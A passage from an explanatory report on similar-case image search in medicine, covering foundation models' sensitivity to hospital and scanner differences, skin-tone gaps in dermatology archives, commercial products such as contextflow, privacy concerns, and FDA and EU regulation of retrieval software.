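More recent networks have the same weakness. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten pathology foundation models on 2,000 patches from five cancers and five centres. For each patch, they looked at the 50 nearest others and calculated

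R = neighbours with the same cancer / neighbours from the same centre

with both counts added up over all patches. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h, which Roesel's team also used, scored 0.93, and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. When Phikon-v2's neighbours led to the wrong cancer, the closest of the misleading patches came from the query's own centre more than 95% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance.

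*Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity* (Zhang, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested whether models match image patches by tissue type or by institution. Each test had a reference patch and two candidates, one with the same type of tissue from another institution and one with a different type from the same institution. On lung slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, where the tissue was either tumour or normal, five pathology models chose the matching tissue 18% to 44% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When all three patches came from one institution, the same models scored 63% to 69%, so they could tell the tissues apart when differences between institutions didn't interfere.

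This test is deliberately harsh, since a real archive usually also contains cases that match on both disease and hospital. The test matters most for a rare tumour whose only match came from another hospital. Roesel's slides all came from one hospital and one scanner model, so that study can't show how well its search would find such a match.

### Attempts to remove the signature

Howard's team tried several ways of adjusting the colours so that all slides look alike, but the network's average AUC for recognising the hospital stayed above 0.85 for every cancer. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes a later comparison of 20 models by Kömen and colleagues, in which even colour correction combined with an adjustment of the embeddings did not fully remove the drop in performance between hospitals.

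It is unclear whether larger training collections improve robustness. Kömen's team found that models trained on more data tended to be more robust (correlation 0.69). Zhang's team saw no such benefit, but compared only five pathology models.

General-purpose language models that accept images did better in Zhang's test, scoring 47% to 59% on the lung slides. In a breast cancer test with two hospitals, the best of them reached 73%, against 64% for the best pathology model. In another with four sources, the gap was only one point. Telling a language model to ignore staining also helped a little. These models compare a few images at a time, so they would be better suited to reordering a short list than to searching a whole archive.

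A more promising correction is to train the network to give the same spot of tissue the same embedding however it was stained and scanned. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) presents SPECTRA, which does this using slides of 46 tissue types, stained with 13 procedures and scanned on seven scanners. In the test, each of seven models had to find the matching spot among 256 candidates, under conditions that included scanners or stains absent from the SPECTRA training. When the scanner changed, the first result was correct 75% to 98% of the time before the training and over 99% afterwards. When the stain changed, accuracy rose from 56–83% to 88–93%.

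However, training and testing used the same tissue, and finding the same spot again is easier than finding another patient with the same disease. Slides of different patients at different hospitals provide better evidence. On these slides, a score that compares same-disease neighbours from other hospitals with different-disease neighbours from the same hospital rose for every model, from a range of 0.47–0.86 to 0.84–0.91, where 1 is ideal. The researchers used this score to decide when to stop training, so it may be slightly inflated.

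A search tool can also leave out results from the query's own hospital. Dehkharghanian's team reports that a network trained with a similar exclusion revealed less about where a slide came from. Accuracy in identifying the institution fell from 73% to 41% for lung slides and from 68% to 43% for brain slides. Excluding these cases makes sense for testing a search engine, but for a pathologist it could remove the best match, and it leaves nothing to search if the archive comes from a single hospital.

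A single-hospital archive largely avoids the problem until the hospital buys a new scanner. Recent cases may then rank above better matches from the old scanner. If the tool returns no results when similarity falls below a fixed threshold, it may also start rejecting good matches because the new images look different.

### Skin tones missing from the archive

Dermatologists often describe skin with the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (very light, always burns) to type VI (deeply pigmented, never burns). According to *CAMEO* (2026), redness on types V and VI often appears purple, brown or grey. Therefore, a dermatologist who wants to know what an inflamed rash looks like on dark skin needs cases on dark skin.

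Archives contain few images of cancer on dark skin. *Colorimeter-Supervised Skin Tone Estimation from Dermatoscopic Images for Fairness Auditing* (2026) estimates that fewer than 1% of the people in two public collections, ISIC 2020 and MILK10k, have skin of type V or VI. If 1% of the images in an archive of 10,000 were of dark skin, and 9% of those showed malignant lesions, the archive would hold nine examples, divided among several cancers. *Definition of an automated Content-Based Image Retrieval (CBIR) system for the comparison* (Baldi, Murace and colleagues, 2009) describes an early retrieval system with 24,804 dermatoscopic images, all from Caucasian patients.

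DermNet, a website that doctors might consult instead of a retrieval system, also has few photographs of psoriasis on dark skin. Only 14 of its 440 psoriasis photographs showed skin of type V or VI, according to *Representation of Psoriasis on the Web for Patients With Skin of Color*.

Published tests of image retrieval don't seem to report results by skin tone, so the closest evidence comes from software that names a diagnosis. HealthDay's *AI Model Exhibits Diagnostic Bias Towards Fitzpatrick I to III Subgroup* (2024) reports that VisualDx, tested on 16 common conditions, was significantly less sensitive for darker skin (types IV to VI) than for lighter skin (types I to III). Accuracy doesn't always fall as skin gets darker. *Skin-R1* (2025) reports that its model was 55% accurate for type III, 49% for type V and 48% for type VI, but least accurate for type II, at 46%.

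Retrieval could also fail if a network matches images by skin colour, as it does by a hospital's stain. For a patient with dark skin, it might then rank cases of the wrong disease on dark skin above cases of the right disease on light skin. Researchers could easily adapt Zhang's test to check for this by replacing the hospital with skin tone.

Such a test needs images with known skin tones, but most public collections don't record them. Groh, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology*, labelled 16,577 photographs from two atlases by skin type and found far more light skin than dark. Software can estimate skin tone faster, but *Revisiting Skin Tone Fairness in Dermatological Lesion Classification* (2023) found that four published methods of estimating it from pixel colours disagreed widely on the same images. The 2026 estimates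 come from a neural network that was trained to match readings from a colorimeter, an instrument that measures skin colour directly, and that clearly outperformed the pixel methods.

With such labels, a search tool could show the dermatologist how many archived cases of a disease are on skin like her patient's, and warn her when there are none. Filling the gap requires photographs of more patients. *DermDiff* generates artificial images of skin disease to make training data more balanced, which may help a network learn. But an artificial image can't serve as a retrieved case, because no patient had the lesion and no biopsy confirmed the diagnosis.

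## Why are these tools still uncommon in clinics?

Few doctors can search for similar cases in their daily work. In May 2026, Spada and colleagues wrote that no commercial retrieval system existed for clinical radiology and that no such tool was widely used for diagnosis in pathology. A general reluctance to use AI doesn't explain this, since they also cite a survey in which 48% of European radiologists reported using AI, mostly to detect or classify findings or to help with reports.

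### What companies sell

The statement about radiology seems to conflict with the history of contextflow, the Vienna company whose prototype Röhrich's team tested. beudamed's *contextflow SERACH Lung CT*, an entry on a website that appears to copy the EU's device database, describes the company's SEARCH Lung CT as a content-based image retrieval application. It lists the software as "on the market" in Austria, Germany and the Netherlands. In July 2022, contextflow announced that Leiden University Medical Center was using the software within its radiology image system.

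The company's next product, ADVANCE Chest CT, combined the search with other functions, including measuring diseased tissue and tracking nodules over time. beudamed's *contextflow ADVANCE Chest CT* lists version 2.1 as on the market in 16 countries.

Since then, contextflow seems to have moved away from search. Schulze's *DICOM Conformance Statement* (2025) describes version 3.4 as a computer-aided detection program. In June 2026, the Australian company 4DMedical agreed to buy contextflow, and contextflow's announcement (2026) described the company as a specialist in lung cancer detection and radiology workflow. A contextflow flyer from July 2026 advertises nodule detection, tissue analysis and calcium scoring, but not similar-case search. The company may still supply the search to existing customers. Sectra's *contextflow ADVANCE Chest CT*, an undated entry in a marketplace for hospital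 image software, lists it as a feature.

The disagreement therefore depends on what counts as a commercial system. If a search function inside a broader product counts, at least one has been on sale in Europe, and Spada's team overstated its case. If the term means a product that a company actively promotes for its similar-case search, the team may be right about contextflow in 2026. A database entry can't settle this, because it shows only that a company registered a product, not that any doctor uses it. A Siemens search product that Pogarell's team tested in 2021 may be another exception.

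The endorsements in contextflow's *ADVANCE Chest CT CE Mark*, an older product description, hint at why the company changed direction. None of the ten doctors and other specialists quoted mentions retrieved cases. A radiologist in Innsbruck says clinicians expect him to measure a disease and its progression, and an imaging specialist in Leiden praises the comparison of follow-up scans. The company chose these quotations, so they are weak evidence, but it had good reason to include praise for its case search.

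Fujifilm's chest CT search was still a prototype when the company described it in September 2025. In dermatology, MetaOptima sells a visual search tool, and in pathology, a company has backed Yottixel from the start. Both facts are consistent with the claim by Spada's team, which is about widespread use in pathology. Pathologists also have good reason not to adopt the slide search engines, which independent tests found too inaccurate for clinical work.

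### Archives and the lack of a common yardstick

Confirming what each patient had is much more work than collecting enough scans, which is no longer the main difficulty in building an archive. For example, contextflow's archive held 22,600 lung CTs from 11,600 patients, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business.

The prototype in the Vienna study didn't need this work because its cases were labelled with patterns such as honeycombing, which an expert can identify from the scan alone. But the label "honeycombing" doesn't show what disease the patient turned out to have. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, describes lung diseases as combinations of 40 patterns, and contextflow's software could detect 19 of them.

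A hospital buying a search tool also has no standard way to compare products. Fujifilm reports that its prototype's top five results averaged 4.37 out of 5 for visual similarity, over 70 queries in an archive of 2,058 cases. In a separate Fujifilm test with 25 queries and 301 cases, 94% of the results for interstitial lung disease belonged to the same broad group as the query, compared with 64% for other lung diseases.

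Both figures depend on the mix of cases, so it can be misleading to read the first as excellent and the second as poor. If a share p of the archive has interstitial lung disease, a random search would be right for a share p of the results for patients with the disease and 1 − p for those without it. Those two shares always average 50%. The prototype's average is 79%, which is clearly better than chance. However, the 301 cases covered 57 diseases, and two patients with interstitial lung disease may need quite different treatment. A buyer couldn't compare these figures with the 80% that Choe's software reached with only four diseases.

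Spada and colleagues doubt that one measure of similarity could ever be enough, because the meaning of "similar" depends on the task. The shape of a lesion matters most for a diagnosis, the change in its volume matters more for judging a treatment, and its location may be decisive in an emergency. Research systems such as MedReCo can rank scans by a chosen structure or disease, although Spada and colleagues write that no existing system lets doctors choose among such criteria when they search. A hospital buying software today may still not have that option.

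### Connecting the search to the hospital

Detection software fits into a radiology department more easily than a search does. Schulze describes how contextflow's program receives a CT scan, analyses it, and sends its results to the hospital's image archive as extra images, a PDF and a structured report. The radiologist finds them beside the scan without having to request them. To search by region of interest, she has to stop, mark an area, wait and look through other patients' scans. Contextflow's program also can't fetch images from the hospital's archive, so searching the hospital's own cases would need another connection.

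A team at the Clinical Hospital of the University of Chile built such a connection. Their software, described in *Content-Based Medical Image Retrieval and Intelligent Interactive Visual Browser for Medical Education* (Sotomayor, Mendoza and colleagues, 2021), collects scans and records in several formats, removes personal data and translates medical terms into standard codes. They warn that this requires local staff who know the standards, and that in a shared project every hospital needs its own program to extract and convert the data.

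The team tested the search on only one question, whether a patient had COVID-19, and the 50 test images came from only eight CT scans. Healthcare professionals who answered a questionnaire thought the system would be very useful, but imaging specialists had not yet formally evaluated it.

Keeping such a system running also costs money. The Chilean software describes each CT slice with 264,192 numbers, which take up about 1 MB at four bytes each. The numbers for a 300-slice scan would take up around 300 MB, possibly more than the scan itself. Whenever developers replace the network, the hospital has to reprocess its whole archive, because embeddings from different networks aren't comparable.

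Doctors also have to find time to use these tools. In some reader studies, searching lengthened the reading, and in others it shortened it. The 31% reduction in reading time that contextflow advertised matches the adjusted estimate from the Vienna study, but that estimate probably overstates the tool's own effect.

### Other patients' images

A similar-case search has to show doctors other patients' scans, whereas a classifier only needs them for training. Spada and colleagues point out that a rare finding or an unusual anatomy can identify a patient even without a name, especially in a small archive. If the search displays the type of a rare tumour, the patient's age and the year, a local doctor or nurse might well recognise the person.

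contextflow responded to European privacy law by installing its software inside each hospital's own network. This keeps the patient's scan in the building. It does less for the people in the archive, whose scans the company has to supply to every hospital that uses the search.

Federated learning lets hospitals train a network together without exchanging images. Each hospital trains the network on its own patients' images and shares only the resulting adjustments. Spada and colleagues caution that an attacker may be able to reconstruct patients' images from these adjustments. A more basic limit for retrieval is that a pathologist still needs another hospital's permission to view its only case of a rare tumour, even though federated learning can improve the embeddings.

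### Does withholding a diagnosis change the rules?

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic software as a medical device unless it meets all four conditions of a law from December 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency currently interprets them:

1. The software doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image or certain kinds of signal.
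2. It works with medical information, such as test results, patient records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or makes recommendations, without dictating the answer.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

A similar-case search arguably meets the fourth condition, since the doctor can inspect every case. But it fails the first if it computes an embedding from the patient's scan. The FDA counts pathology and dermatology images as medical images, and it treats an ordinary photograph as one when software analyses it for a medical purpose.

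Similar-case search is very probably a device under the FDA's guidance, although the guidance contains no example of one. The closest example is software that produces a ranked list of possible diagnoses from an image, which the FDA treats as a device because it fails the first two conditions. The FDA's reasons don't include naming diagnoses, so removing the names wouldn't change the software's status.

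| Software | What it analyses | Status in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Finds similar diagnosed cases | The patient's image | Device (inferred) |
| Ranks possible diagnoses | The patient's image | Device |
| Drafts a report summary with a specific diagnosis | The radiologist's own findings | FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules if the other conditions hold |
| Suggests follow-up for a lung patient and shows averages for similar patients | Age and daily steps | Not a device if it explains its basis |

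The last row shows that comparing a patient with similar patients is acceptable in itself. A developer might therefore try to avoid regulation by building a tool that searches with the radiologist's written description instead of the scan. The tool could still fail the second condition, because the FDA expects information from outside the patient's record to be verified and reliable, like guidelines and peer-reviewed studies. An archive of old cases with disputed labels might not qualify. A tool meant purely for teaching seems more likely to avoid regulation, since the device rules apply to software intended for diagnosis, treatment or prevention.

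European rules have a similar effect. The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs diagnostic decisions in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could do. Retrieved cases inform such decisions whether or not the software adds a diagnosis. beudamed lists SEARCH Lung CT as class IIa, the same class as its successor with automatic detection. This comparison doesn't isolate retrieval, however, because the search product also suggested differential diagnoses.

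Spada and colleagues describe retrieval as a regulatory grey zone because regulators wrote their rules mainly for tools that give a yes-or-no answer. The uncertainty is probably more about how a company should prove that a search tool works than about whether the tool is a medical device. A regulator can compare a cancer score with the biopsy result, but there is no single correct list of five similar cases, and the list can change whenever the hospital adds cases to its archive.

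A company can avoid this difficulty by reducing the comparison to a score. According to contextflow, which offers RevealAI-Lung as part of its software, the program rates how similar a nodule is to earlier nodules that turned out benign or malignant. The FDA (2026) cleared it in January as diagnostic software for suspected cancer, after finding it substantially equivalent to products already on the market. A tool that returns a ranked list of cases may have no equivalent product to cite.

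British assessors also concentrated on the part of a search product that was easiest to measure. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived computer-aided detection (CAD) software*, guidance from NICE, which advises England's health service, groups SEARCH Lung CT with programs that find and measure lung nodules. For people scanned for reasons other than suspected lung cancer, NICE found too little evidence to recommend any of these programs outside research. NICE was assessing nodule detection and did not consider whether showing similar cases is useful.

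### Competition and new uses from general AI models

General AI models can suggest diagnoses from a photograph, a scan or a written description. They compete with similar-case search because a doctor can read a short list of diagnoses much faster than she can compare five scans.

US regulation may help competing models that work with text. Carey reports in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* that the 2026 changes to FDA guidance could allow wider use of language models in radiology. Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute told her that software which analyses images directly still counts as a device. A company could therefore find it easier to sell a model that reads the radiologist's findings than an image search tool.

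However, a text model has only the radiologist's written description to work from. If she overlooks the trapped air in a scarred lung, the model may never suggest hypersensitivity pneumonitis, but an image search could still return a case that draws her attention to it.

General models could also create a new use for retrieval. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches an archive and gives the results to a language model, which uses them in its answer. For a puzzling skin lesion, the model might receive the photograph with the ten most similar biopsied cases. A hospital could cover a newly described disease by adding cases to the archive, without retraining the model, much as Tschandl's 2018 search handled diagnoses that its network had not been trained on.

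Having a model read the retrieved cases could increase demand for retrieval software while reducing the number of doctors who look at the cases themselves. If the model shows only its conclusion, a dermatologist can't judge the cases behind it. Showing her the cases would let her check them, but they wouldn't be independent evidence for the conclusion.

Spada and colleagues list explaining an AI prediction with similar earlier cases as one clinical use of retrieval. They also warn that foundation models are still largely unvalidated for retrieval, and that researchers have documented sex and race biases in X-ray foundation models. Future demand for retrieval probably depends on whether hospitals want an answer they can check or are content with one that is usually right.

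### Searching by the course of a disease

Almost all similar-case searches compare scans from a single point in each patient's disease. Suppose two patients each have scarring in 10% of their lungs. In one, it has grown from 9% over five years, and in the other from 2% in a year. An ordinary search would treat them as close matches, although the second patient's disease is far more aggressive.

Spada and colleagues propose trajectory retrieval, which would compare whole series of scans together with clinical data such as treatments. It would show what happened to earlier patients whose disease had developed in a similar way, rather than predict the current patient's future. Contextflow's customers praised the ability to follow a disease over time, which fits this proposal. Spada's team knows of no earlier proposal of this kind for clinical radiology, and the closest existing test collection,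 TemMed-Bench, has only two time points per patient.

The software would have to decide when two patients' disease courses are alike even though patients have scans at irregular intervals. It would also need the scan dates, which hospitals often delete when they anonymise scans. Hospitals could instead shift all of a patient's dates by the same number of days, which hides the real dates but preserves the intervals. But the intervals and the series of images can still help identify someone, so a longer history increases the privacy risk.

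The way a disease progressed in similar past patients may not predict how it will progress in a new one. If the earlier patients took a drug that is no longer used, their later scans show the disease's course under that drug rather than under current treatment. Patients who died early or moved away have short records and may drop out of the archive, which would make the typical course look milder or more severe than it is.

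Spada's team wants researchers to build shared collections with confirmed diagnoses and agreed measures, then test such searches in several hospitals, and only then run pilots in routine care. Even a successful system would offer little to a patient having a first scan, because there are no earlier images to compare.
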